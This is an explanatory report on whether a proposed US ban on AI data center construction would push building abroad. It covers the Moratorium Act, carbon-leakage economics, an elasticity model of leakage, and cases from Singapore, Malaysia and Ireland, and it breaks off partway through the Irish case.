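# Would a US Ban on AI Data Center Construction Push Them Abroad?

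## What has been proposed in the United States, and what counts as leakage?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. During 2026, politicians in both major American parties called for a national halt to the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence. Opponents answered that companies would build them in other countries instead. Economists call this leakage, a term from climate policy for emissions that rise abroad because a government restricted them at home. Congress has not enacted a ban, so nobody has seen how much construction one would push abroad. Any estimate has to rest on economic theory, the effects of other governments' restrictions, models of where companies choose to build, or deals that companies have already signed abroad.

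### What an AI data center does

AI data centers differ from older ones mainly in how much power they use in a given space. The specialized chips that run AI models draw far more electricity than ordinary server processors, and operators pack them tightly. A single rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a wardrobe, can draw more than 100 kilowatts. It is hard to remove that much heat with air, so many operators pipe liquid to the chips instead.

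The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips run together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers that make up a model until it performs well. Companies like to keep these chips on one site or on closely linked sites because the chips constantly exchange results. Frontier training means training the most capable new models. Inference means running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Each request needs only a few chips, which can be in many different places. The same data hall can often do either job, so a halt to construction would limit capacity for both.

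Companies describe the size of these sites in megawatts, a measure of how fast a site draws electricity. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt, averaged over a year. A 20-megawatt data center running at full power uses about as much electricity as 17,000 homes, and a one-gigawatt campus about as much as 800,000. Because AI chips draw fairly predictable amounts of power, megawatts are also a rough measure of compute, the processing power that the chips supply.

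### The Moratorium Act

The most concrete proposal for a national ban is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, sponsors it in the House. Section 3 contains the ban, which would cover facilities that meet the bill's definition of an AI data center.

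All the buildings and fixed equipment on one site, or on connected sites, count as a single data center if the same company or corporate group owns or operates them, so a developer could not avoid the rule by splitting a campus into small pieces. The site is an AI data center if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It also counts as one if its peak power exceeds 20 megawatts and its equipment can either deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack or cool the hardware with liquid.

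Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did not define "at scale", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a 10-megawatt hall used to answer chatbot queries. The power-and-equipment test is clearer, but it would cover some facilities that have nothing to do with AI, such as a 30-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer used to forecast the weather. It would not cover a 30-megawatt site that stores email on air-cooled, low-power racks.

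From the day the bill became law, nobody could "commence or proceed" with the construction or upgrading of such a site, so half-built projects would stop along with planned ones. Existing data centers could keep operating, but the bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. If replacing old chips with new ones counts as an upgrade, American AI capacity would more or less stop growing. If it doesn't, companies could keep raising the output of their existing data centers and would have less reason to look abroad.

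The ban has no end date and would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to provide for federal review and approval of AI products before release, and ensure that workers share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies that prevent job losses. Under those laws, new data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the climate or the environment, or receive government subsidies. They would also have to provide union jobs, and affected communities would have the right to refuse them. Congress could take years to agree on these terms, or never agree. A company may wait out a pause it expects to last one year, but an open-ended ban gives it a much stronger reason to build somewhere else.

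No national ban is in force, and the bill has not come to a vote. The Senate version went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee on March 25. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on June 24 with nine cosponsors, and it went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs. New York was the first state to act. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more, until officials finish an environmental study. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. The legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4, with a one-year halt on permits above 20 megawatts. The bill had still not reached Hochul on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers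 Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott on August 3 ordered a halt to grid approvals for data centers until the state had audited them, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). Maine came close to a statewide ban, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. At the local level, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, counted 116 municipalities with moratoriums at the end of June. On November 3 voters decided 41 local measures in ten states, and all but one went against data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The Ohio towns of Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua adopted outright bans.

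### Defining leakage

Local bans already stop particular projects. A developer gave up plans for a 100-megawatt site in Oldham County, Kentucky, when the county stopped taking applications and declined to exempt those already filed, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke in *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). A developer blocked by a local ban can try another county or state, but a national ban would leave only foreign sites, existing data centers or no project at all.

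Leakage is an increase in an activity abroad that a restriction at home *causes*. The leakage rate is that increase divided by the decrease at home:

leakage rate = (construction abroad with the ban − construction abroad without it) ÷ (construction at home without the ban − construction at home with it)

At a leakage rate of 0 percent, the ban reduces world construction by the full amount that the home country gives up, while at 100 percent all of that construction moves abroad and the world total stays the same.

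Suppose, with invented numbers, that over two years companies would have added 10 gigawatts in the United States and 6 gigawatts in the rest of the world. With a ban, American construction falls to zero and the rest of the world adds 9 gigawatts. The ban caused 3 of those 9 gigawatts, so the leakage rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent, and the world adds 9 gigawatts instead of 16. Counting all 9 gigawatts built abroad as leakage would put the rate at 90 percent, which is too high. Counting only the increase over the previous two years could also overstate it. If the rest of the world had added 4 gigawatts in that earlier period, foreign construction would have risen by 5 gigawatts, but 2 of those 5 would have been added without the ban.

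We can observe construction either with a ban or without one, but not both, so the other case has to be estimated. That includes the bottom of the fraction, the US construction lost to a ban. In Texas, regulators reported a queue of roughly 1,800 proposed projects asking for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, with data centers making up about 90 percent. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, calls many of these applications plainly speculative, and only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. Counting the whole queue as construction lost to a ban would inflate the bottom of the fraction and make leakage look too small.

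A data center counts as leakage if the ban caused it to be built abroad, whoever owns it. An American company's data center in India, for example, does not count if the company would have built it there anyway. Leakage also has to be defined for a specific activity, because construction, frontier training and carbon emissions can each leak at a different rate under the same ban. A country might attract many new buildings without attracting the largest training runs, or attract buildings that run on cleaner power than the American ones.

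### Who says construction would move

The claim that a ban would push data centers overseas is common among its opponents. The evidence they offer for it is thin.

In the Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future*, Michael Bellaman wrote that a halt "would simply shift investment, talent, and innovation elsewhere." Bellaman heads Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association whose members build data centers. He reports that US spending on data center construction has grown by $16 billion since the start of 2024, while spending on other private nonresidential construction has fallen by $55 billion. These figures are some evidence of what American builders stand to lose, but not of how much foreign builders would gain.

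Austin Gae, a policy analyst at the Advancing American Freedom Foundation, made a more specific argument in The Washington Times (2026). Gae argued that a ban would send capital to other countries, and noted that companies are already investing in data centers in India and in the Nordic countries, which have cool climates and cheap electricity. This shows that companies find these places attractive. But companies are making these investments with no American ban in force, so they belong to the 6 gigawatts in the example above. Gae needs a reason to think that a ban would increase investment in these places, and a rough estimate of the increase. The article gives no such estimate.

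Cato's version is the most cautious. It warns that without enough data centers, people who need large amounts of computing to develop AI applications might have to move to regions that provide it. This concern is mainly about startups' access to computing, and those regions could as easily be American ones. Cato adds that a federal moratorium could hurt the country's competitiveness, again without giving a figure.

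Depp, writing on the law-and-economics site Truth on the Market, gives the fullest argument for leakage. Depp argues that demand for computing persists after a government forbids a data center, so "the facility simply goes elsewhere." Most of the examples concern competition among American states and towns, where the argument is strongest because a developer who leaves Pennsylvania for Ohio keeps the same currency, the same federal law and much the same supply chain. Moving to another country is harder, and Depp does not show that the argument applies fully there. Depp also lists how developers respond to expensive power or long waits. Besides relocating, they may use less electricity, shift work to off-peak hours or abandon the project, none of which is leakage. If some developers would respond to a ban in those ways, the leakage rate is below 100 percent, even though demand persists.

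Others make the claim in passing. Newsday reported that New York's building unions told legislators a state moratorium would send data centers elsewhere. The claim is plausible, and companies surely would build some additional capacity abroad. But opponents have not estimated how much, or separated the construction a ban would cause from construction already happening.

### What supporters answer

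The bill's sponsors do not deny that construction could move abroad. To address this, they included a separate section that would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. According to the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), this would "stop a global race" to build dangerous AI or to eliminate jobs. The sponsors do not estimate leakage with or without the export ban.

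The bill's findings do include statements by two people who have the same worry, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. A halt to American construction alone would not meet either man's condition.

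Whether relocation abroad is a problem depends on why someone supports the bill. At a press conference on November 17, House Democrats and members-elect urged its passage, and Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained of rising costs, a strained grid, and dirty air and water, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). A data center that moves from Maine to Norway stops straining Maine's grid, so relocation is a good outcome for a voter concerned about local electricity bills. It is a problem for those who want less carbon in the atmosphere or slower progress toward dangerous AI, because the effects of both cross borders.

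### Local opposition

Polls suggest that companies will have trouble finding American sites whatever Congress does. Depp reports a July 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their own community, though some of them may accept one elsewhere. A Bowling Green State University poll in October asked Ohioans a broader question, and 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to Trapnell. Ohio has more than 200 operating data centers.

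The November elections moved national politics in the same direction. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri responded to the defeat by calling for his own national moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium*, 2026). President Trump's administration favors rapid construction, so a ban would probably need either the White House to change its position or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says a similar bill is likely in the new Congress but its support is unclear (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026).

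State and local restrictions could produce some leakage without any federal law. As long as developers can build in another state, most displaced projects will presumably move there. That becomes harder as more states restrict construction, especially large ones. Texas has the second-most data centers of any state, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

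Local opposition blocked or delayed at least $156 billion in projects in 2025, across 48 projects with published values, according to a *New York Times* figure cited by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), from the law firm McGuireWoods, puts the value of projects blocked or delayed by local bans and restrictions at $64 billion. Both totals combine cancelled and delayed projects, and neither firm reports how many developers built in another state, how many went abroad, and how many gave up.

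## How do economists measure leakage, and how large has it been for carbon?

Neither side in the American debate has estimated how much construction would move abroad. Economists have asked the same question about carbon emissions since the early 1990s. Before a policy starts, they simulate it in a model of the economy. Afterward, they compare the companies or countries it restricted with similar ones it did not. The simulations have usually shown more leakage than the comparisons. A carbon price is much milder than a construction ban, so neither set of figures applies directly to data centers, but many of the reasons for high or low leakage do.

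### How emissions move

Much of the research concerns emissions trading, in which a government caps the total emissions of a group of power stations and factories and issues permits up to the cap. Each plant must hand in a permit for every ton it emits. Companies can buy and sell the permits, so emitting carbon has a price. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of such systems and sorted leakage into five channels.

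When people talk about leakage, they usually mean the competitiveness channel. The permit price makes European steel more expensive, so some customers buy from a mill in Turkey instead. At first the Turkish mill runs for more hours. Over several years, steel companies also build new mills in Turkey or stop replacing old ones in Europe. Economists call the quick response operational leakage and the slow one investment leakage. A construction ban would affect investment from the first day, because it would stop new data centers but leave existing ones running.

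The energy channel causes leakage even if no company moves. When Europe burns less coal and oil, fuel gets cheaper on the world market, and factories and drivers elsewhere buy more of it.

New technology can instead reduce emissions abroad, which economists call negative leakage. A company that develops a cleaner furnace to save on permits in Europe can install the same furnace in its foreign plants, and emissions there fall. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) describe another cause in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*. If a multinational cannot easily replace its European output with foreign output, higher costs in Europe raise the price of its products everywhere, sales drop, and its foreign plants cut back too. In their model, leakage is positive only if the company can shift production between locations more easily than its customers can do without the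 product. The discussion of data centers below makes a similar comparison between how easily builders can move and how easily users can go without.

Chen and colleagues' other two channels matter less for a construction ban. In one, climate policy makes some countries richer and others poorer, which changes what they buy and therefore what they emit. In the other, leakage happens inside the restricted region because the rules cover only some plants. Data center construction could leak this way if a developer built several 19-megawatt halls in different towns to stay under a 20-megawatt limit.

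### What the models predict

Most economists forecast leakage with a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for what every industry in every region buys, makes and sells. The modeler chooses numbers that make the equations reproduce a year of real trade, adds a carbon price in one region, and solves the equations again. The difference between the two solutions gives the cut in emissions at home and the increase abroad. The result depends heavily on the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch between the domestic and foreign versions of a product. The higher the elasticity, the higher the leakage forecast.

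Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 leakage estimates from 25 modeling studies. Without any measures against leakage, the estimates typically ran from 5 to 25 percent and averaged 14 percent. With a border charge on the carbon in imports, they averaged 6 percent.

Chen and colleagues found a higher average, 27 percent, across 25 modeling studies of emissions trading, with individual estimates from −8 to 90 percent. The type of model probably explains part of the gap. Nearly all the studies Branger and Quirion reviewed simulate the whole economy, while more than a third of those in the newer review use simpler models, often of one industry such as steel or cement. Chen and colleagues found that whole-economy models gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower, other things equal.

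These averages reflect modelers' assumptions as much as real-world conditions. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Misch and Wingender (2021), cites one modeler whose estimates ranged from 25 to 130 percent, depending on how companies were assumed to compete and how easily buyers could switch suppliers. A rate above 100 percent means the policy raises world emissions, because the foreign plants that take over the work are dirtier than the ones they replace.

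The modelers agree that leakage shrinks as climate policy covers more of the world. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another 10 percent of global emissions lowers the leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. They also cite a simulation in which leakage through the competitiveness channel falls from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joins Europe's climate policy. For data centers, the equivalent question is how much of the world's new capacity could still legally be built elsewhere.

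The studies disagree about whether stricter policies cause more leakage. Branger and Quirion found that the leakage rate rises with the size of the cut a government demands. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect from the size of the cut, and a slightly lower leakage rate at higher carbon prices, perhaps because higher prices push companies to adopt cleaner methods. That explanation doesn't apply well to a construction ban, since a company can't comply by building a cleaner data center.

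### What happened after governments acted

The earliest large test was the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for 37 industrialized countries but none for China or India. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, calculated how much carbon was emitted to make the goods that 40 countries traded with each other in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. If Kyoto caused leakage, countries with limits should have begun to import more carbon from countries without them. They estimated that these imports were about 8 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The estimate fell to 2 percent when they compared changes from one year to the next, and to 3 percent when they left out China and the formerly communist countries.

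Aichele and Felbermayr found an 8 percent rise in imported carbon, but calculating a leakage rate also requires the emissions cut at home, and they warn that their result can't be compared with the models' figures. In a companion paper, they estimated that Kyoto cut emissions inside the committed countries by 7 percent but did not lower their carbon footprints, which count emissions from everything a country consumes, wherever it is made. Misch and Wingender report that the pair later combined the two kinds of result into a leakage rate of about 40 percent. That is one of the highest figures based on observed behavior, and other economists dispute it. Kyoto's limits applied to whole countries at once, so it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of a recession or other events in the same years.

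The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, is a cleaner test because it covers larger plants and exempts smaller ones in the same industry. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2017) compared the carbon in traded goods with four measures of how strictly the market treated each industry and found no evidence of leakage.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied multinational companies, which already have plants on several continents and so should find it easiest to move production. They used data that 1,122 companies reported to investors on their emissions in each region between 2007 and 2014. The carbon market regulated 261 of these companies. Europe's share of total emissions did not fall faster at the regulated companies than at the others, as it would have if they had moved emissions out of Europe. The regulated companies cut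 their European emissions by about 9 percent relative to the rest, and the researchers calculate that leakage could account for at most about 14 percent of the cuts.

That ceiling is a little less certain than it looks. In a separate test, the study estimated emissions in Europe and outside it directly. Outside Europe, the regulated companies' emissions rose by 6 to 21 percent of the size of the European cut, depending on which companies the sample included. The data are noisy enough that the true increase could be zero or larger than these estimates. And because the study tracked each company's own emissions, it would have missed a European steelmaker losing customers to a separate company in India.

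Researchers who studied investment found more movement than those who studied emissions. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe a study of Italian companies in which the carbon market slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries and had a larger effect on their production. A study of German companies also found extra investment abroad, but only among a small group with relatively little invested in plant and machinery. Chen and colleagues also conclude that investment moved out of regulated regions in Europe and China. In the United States, they report leakage through electricity, as states with a carbon market bought power from neighbors without one. This is one of the closer comparisons for data centers, because computing, like electricity, can be delivered across borders by cable.

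Companies' own predictions are a poorer guide to leakage. In a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries, also cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, regulated companies were more likely than others to say they would consider shrinking their European operations by up to 10 percent in response to future carbon prices. Studies of what companies later did with their emissions show a much smaller effect.

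Misch and Wingender suspected that carbon prices had been too low and too uniform for their effects to be easy to detect, so they used energy prices instead. Energy taxes vary widely across countries and industries, and a fuel tax affects a factory much as a carbon price does. Their data cover 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. When energy prices rose by 1 percent, domestic emissions fell by 0.52 percent and the carbon in exports fell by 0.32 percent. The carbon in imports rose by only 0.016 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

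The leakage estimate then counts lost exports and extra imports as emissions that reappear abroad. For the United States, the carbon in exports equals about 9 percent of domestic emissions, and the carbon in imports about 36 percent. Lost exports therefore move 0.32 percent of 9 percent, or about 0.030 percent of domestic emissions, and extra imports move 0.016 percent of 36 percent, or about 0.006 percent. The total, 0.036 percent, is about 7 percent of the 0.52 percent cut. This leakage rate is the lowest in the sample. The average across countries is 25 percent, and the rate for 14 older EU members and the United Kingdom, taken together, is 15 percent.

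The American rate is low mainly because American industry sells most of its output at home. That is a weak reason to expect low leakage from a construction ban, since customers in Ohio can use a data center in Norway without anyone shipping goods. Misch and Wingender say their rates may be too low for large economies because the estimates leave out the energy channel.

More recent estimates fall in the same range. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, studied 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3 percent, but the average was 14 percent because a minority of sectors leaked heavily, mostly those in small, open economies and in emission-intensive industries such as basic metals. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, studied cement and steel plants in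 *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage* and found that trade offset about 13 percent of the emission cuts from carbon prices.

### Why measured leakage was often small, and whether a ban is different

Apart from the disputed Kyoto figure, most average rates based on real behavior lie between zero and 25 percent. One reason they are low is that the policies were weak. The price of a European permit fell from €24 a ton in 2008 to €4 in 2013, which gave companies little reason to move a factory. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues say that their result concerns modest differences in carbon prices. When they tested whether leakage appears only at higher prices, they found some signs that it does, but the evidence was too weak to be conclusive. A ban is, in economic terms, an infinite price on new construction, because a company cannot pay to keep building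 at home.

The European Commission also gave free permits to the industries it thought most likely to leave, which partly offset their cost of staying. A steelmaker with free permits still gains by emitting less, because it can sell the permits it doesn't need, but it doesn't face a large new bill. Congress could copy this only by writing exemptions into the ban, which would weaken it.

The cost of moving also matters. A steel mill lasts for decades, and an owner who moves production abroad gives up money already spent on the old mill. This fits the German finding that the companies that invested abroad had less money tied up in plant. A company choosing a site for its next data center has usually spent little on either location, so it has much less to abandon. A half-built project is the exception, because the Moratorium Act would stop work and the developer would lose much of the money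 already spent, whether or not it started again in another country.

The last reason is that companies could comply without moving. In Misch and Wingender's data, a 1 percent rise in energy prices cut energy use by about 0.35 percent, partly because companies became more efficient. Under a construction ban, companies could similarly meet some demand by running existing data centers harder, writing software that needs fewer chips per task, or, if the law allowed it, replacing old chips with new ones. This would reduce the pressure to build abroad.

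A ban would probably cause a higher leakage rate than carbon prices have, if companies can get foreign sites built. The carbon studies provide very little evidence on whether they can. A Turkish steel mill with idle furnaces can raise output within a month, but a country without spare electricity cannot host a new gigawatt campus for several years at any price.

### Limits on oil and gas production

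A carbon price reduces demand for fuel, which makes fuel cheaper, so people elsewhere burn more. A ban on data center construction instead reduces the supply of computing, which raises its price and gives suppliers elsewhere a reason to build more. Limits on oil and gas drilling are a closer comparison, because they also reduce supply and other producers respond to the higher price.

Prest (2022), in *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands*, modeled a ban on new leases to drill on federal land and in federal waters. After subtracting leakage, the ban still cut emissions by about a quarter as much as officials had originally projected for the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 federal rule on power stations. It also cost the government $5 billion a year in royalties, the share of revenue that drillers pay the landowner.

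In testimony to Congress, Prest (2021) explained that a ban on new federal leases would reduce federal production gradually, over more than a decade, because existing leases last ten years or more and companies could keep drilling on them. Meanwhile, production would rise on state and private land and in other countries. Prest also found that a milder measure, a higher royalty rate, reduced production by only one-twentieth as much as the leasing ban. This is another reason to be careful about using studies of modest prices to predict the effects of a prohibition.

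The Moratorium Act would take effect sooner than a leasing ban because it would stop projects already under construction. It would also leave fewer domestic substitutes. Federal lands produced more than 10 percent of American oil and gas in 2023, according to Resources for the Future's *How Would More Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Emissions?* (2024). Companies also drill on state and private land, so a driller shut out of federal land in New Mexico may find another site nearby, but a data center developer under a national ban could not build elsewhere in the country. Some of the leakage that stays inside the country in Prest's model would therefore, in the case of data centers, have to go abroad or not happen.

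The oil studies are also useful for their method. In Resources for the Future's *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon Emissions?*, a brief on the opposite policy, Prest estimates in turn how many wells a change in leasing would add, how much oil and gas they would produce, how much of that would merely replace production elsewhere, and the net effect on emissions. Prest estimates that a long expansion of leasing would add 1.2 billion tons of greenhouse gas through 2050. An estimate for data centers would need the same steps, starting with how many of the announced American projects companies would have built without a ban.

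### A formula for a small cut

Economists can express leakage from a supply cut as a short formula with two elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to a change in price. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent rise in price brings a 2 percent response.

Suppose a government removes a small amount of new computing capacity at home, raising the price of compute by *p* percent. Let *e* be the elasticity of foreign supply, *s* the foreign share of the capacity added worldwide each year, and *d* the percentage of capacity that buyers give up when the price rises by 1 percent (the size of the demand elasticity).

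Foreign builders respond to the higher price by adding *e·p* percent more than before. Since they account for only a share *s* of the world's additions, this increases the world total by *e·s·p* percent. Buyers, facing the higher price, want *d·p* percent less. Between them, the new foreign capacity and the abandoned demand must fill the gap that the government created:

cut at home = e·s·p + d·p

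Leakage is the foreign part divided by the whole cut. The price change *p* appears in every term and cancels out:

L = e·s ÷ (e·s + d)

In an invented example, the world adds 20 gigawatts a year, 15 in the United States and 5 elsewhere, so *s* is 0.25. With *e* = 2 and *d* = 1, the formula gives 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33 percent. If Washington blocked 0.2 gigawatts, foreign builders would add 0.067 gigawatts and buyers would do without the other 0.133. If foreign builders responded more strongly, with *e* = 4, and buyers were less willing to go without, with *d* = 0.5, the formula would give 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67 percent. Foreign builders would then add 0.133 gigawatts, and buyers would do without 0.067.

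Depp argued on Truth on the Market that demand for computing persists after a ban, which amounts to claiming that *d* is small. If *d* were zero, leakage would be 100 percent for any positive *e*. If AI companies and their customers cut back when compute becomes expensive, leakage could be modest even with eager foreign builders.

A total ban, though, would remove 15 of the 20 gigawatts in this example, and elasticities that describe a 1 percent change in price may be useless for a 50 percent change. If they did hold at any price, the price of compute would rise until foreign builders supplied all that buyers still wanted. That happens when 5·*P*^*e* = 20·*P*^(−*d*), where *P* is the new price divided by the old one. In the first case, the price rises by 59 percent, foreign builders add 12.6 gigawatts instead of 5, and leakage is 7.6 ÷ 15, or 51 percent. In the second case, the price rises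 by 36 percent, foreign builders add 17.1 gigawatts, and leakage is 81 percent.

Both rates are higher than the formula's because foreign builders make up a larger part of the market as the American part disappears. But reaching them would require construction outside the United States to grow to two and a half or three and a half times its previous rate. If foreign builders ran out of power, equipment or communities willing to host data centers before reaching that pace, *e* would fall sharply and leakage would be far lower than either method predicts.

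### When the supply of chips is fixed

The formula implicitly assumes that foreign builders can buy as many AI chips as before at the same price. But a ban would also change the chip market, because it would remove the largest group of construction sites that chipmakers supply.

Suppose chip factories make a fixed number of AI chips each year and will sell them for whatever they can get. In the first example, buyers responded to the 0.2-gigawatt cut by doing without 0.133 gigawatts. Here, the chips for that 0.133 gigawatts still get made. Their makers lower the price until they all sell, and foreign data centers that were not worth building at the old price become worth building. Every chip that a ban keeps out of a new American data center goes into a foreign one, so leakage is 100 percent.

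This resembles the energy channel for carbon. When Europe uses less oil, the price falls and other countries burn the oil Europe didn't. If the United States installed fewer chips, their price would likewise fall and other countries would install the rest. The world would have as much compute as before, so AI companies would pay about the same for it. Chipmakers would earn less, and the owners of foreign sites with electricity would earn more.

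In reality chipmakers would eventually respond to lower prices by making fewer chips. Let *c* be the percentage by which they cut output when chip prices fall by 1 percent, and *f* the percentage by which foreign builders increase construction for the same fall. Chip output must fall by as much as chip purchases do, so chip prices have to fall by *d* ÷ *c* percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of compute. Foreign builders respond to both prices, and their total response is *e* + *f·d* ÷ *c* instead of *e*.

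With that included, the formula for a small cut gives a leakage rate of 50 percent when *s* = 0.25, *d* = 1, *e* and *f* are both 2, and *c* = 1. When *c* is 0.25, so that chipmakers barely adjust production, the rate is 71 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as *c* approaches zero. The original 33 percent applies only if chipmakers cut production so readily that the price of chips never falls.

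Over the first year or two, leakage would depend on whether chip production or foreign construction was harder to change. Cheap chips would not help a developer in a country whose grid has no spare power. If foreign construction could not expand fast enough, some chips would sit in warehouses, and others would go into existing American data centers if the law allowed companies to replace old chips. An export ban like the one in the Moratorium Act would also reduce leakage, to the extent that it kept chips out of countries with room for them.

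## What happened when other governments restricted data centers or energy-hungry computing?

How much construction would leave the United States depends largely on how strongly builders elsewhere respond, and carbon prices are a poor guide to that. Governments in Singapore, Ireland, the Netherlands and China have restricted data centers or similar computing directly, as have many American towns and counties. Economists have estimated a leakage rate of about a third for one of these restrictions, China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining. For the others, the evidence is mostly capacity figures from before and after, which are easy to misread because many include unbuilt data centers.

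### Singapore and its neighbors

Singapore, a major data center hub for Southeast Asia, approved 14 data centers on industrial State land in the five years to early 2021, with a total capacity of 768 megawatts. In the previous five years, it had approved 12, totaling 307 megawatts. The government decided to slow this growth because data centers use so much electricity and water, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). It told the industry in 2019, then stopped releasing State land for data centers and paused their development on existing State land.

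Data centers already operating in Singapore kept running during the pause. The country had more than 70 of them in 2021, totaling about 1,000 megawatts, according to the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). In January 2022 the ministry said it had completed its review and would be "more selective" from then on. iTNews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reported a limit of 60 megawatts of new capacity a year, well under half the earlier rate. The government opened a second round of applications in December 2025, for at least 200 megawatts, according to the law firm Mallesons. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information reported that national capacity had passed 1.4 gigawatts by February 2026 (*MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity*, 2026). The pause therefore slowed the growth of Singapore's data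 center capacity but did not end it.

In the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, data center capacity rose from 10 megawatts in 2019 to 1.3 gigawatts in 2022, according to a Jakarta Post article carried in Borneo Bulletin (*Byte-sized potential*). The later figure probably includes data centers that were not yet operating. The market research firm DC Byte (2024) put Johor's total at just over 1.5 gigawatts in February 2024, counting sites that were under construction, committed or in early planning.

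Data centers in Johor were using far less electricity than their planned capacity at the end of 2024. At that time, 19 data centers across Malaysia were using 434.5 megawatts, according to The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). Eight of them, in the Klang Valley around Kuala Lumpur, had a combined capacity of 108 megawatts. The 11 projects in Johor must therefore have been using at least 326 megawatts, compared with a planned capacity of 2,248.

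These figures allow a crude estimate of leakage. Singapore had approved 768 megawatts in five years, or about 154 megawatts a year, so a three-year pause meant roughly 460 megawatts less approved capacity. If the pause had caused all of Johor's 326 megawatts, the leakage rate would be about 70 percent. If Johor's figure were instead the 1.3 gigawatts in the news reports, the rate would be about 280 percent.

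Even 70 percent is very uncertain, because it compares approved capacity in one country with electricity use in another. The estimate is too low in one respect, since Johor's operators had built more than they were using. Yong reports in *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* that Malaysian data centers used 603 megawatts in June 2025, less than half of the demand they had declared. But the estimate is too high in another respect, since Singapore kept its tight limit after 2022 and so lost more than 460 megawatts by the end of 2024. Some of Johor's growth would also have happened without the pause, particularly once demand for AI took off in 2023.

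Johor has its own attractions. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) lists abundant land, low construction costs and cheap electricity, but also says that the pause "redirected hyperscalers [the largest cloud companies] to Malaysia". The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024), adds economic cooperation between Johor and Singapore.

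The Indonesian island of Batam is also very close to Singapore, so it should have boomed too if closeness had been enough. It did get some projects. iTNews Asia reports that the Chinese operator GDS announced a 54-megawatt data center in Johor and a 28-megawatt one in Batam, and that Data Centre First, a Singaporean company, announced 30 megawatts in Batam. But all of Indonesia was operating only about 300 megawatts, according to Borneo Bulletin. The pause gave developers a reason to leave Singapore, and most seem to have gone where land and electricity were easiest to get.

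### Dublin and the Netherlands

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to offer a new data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. It did not declare a moratorium, which it considered inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the Irish law firm William Fry describes the result as a "de facto" moratorium, and it lasted until December 2025 around Dublin.

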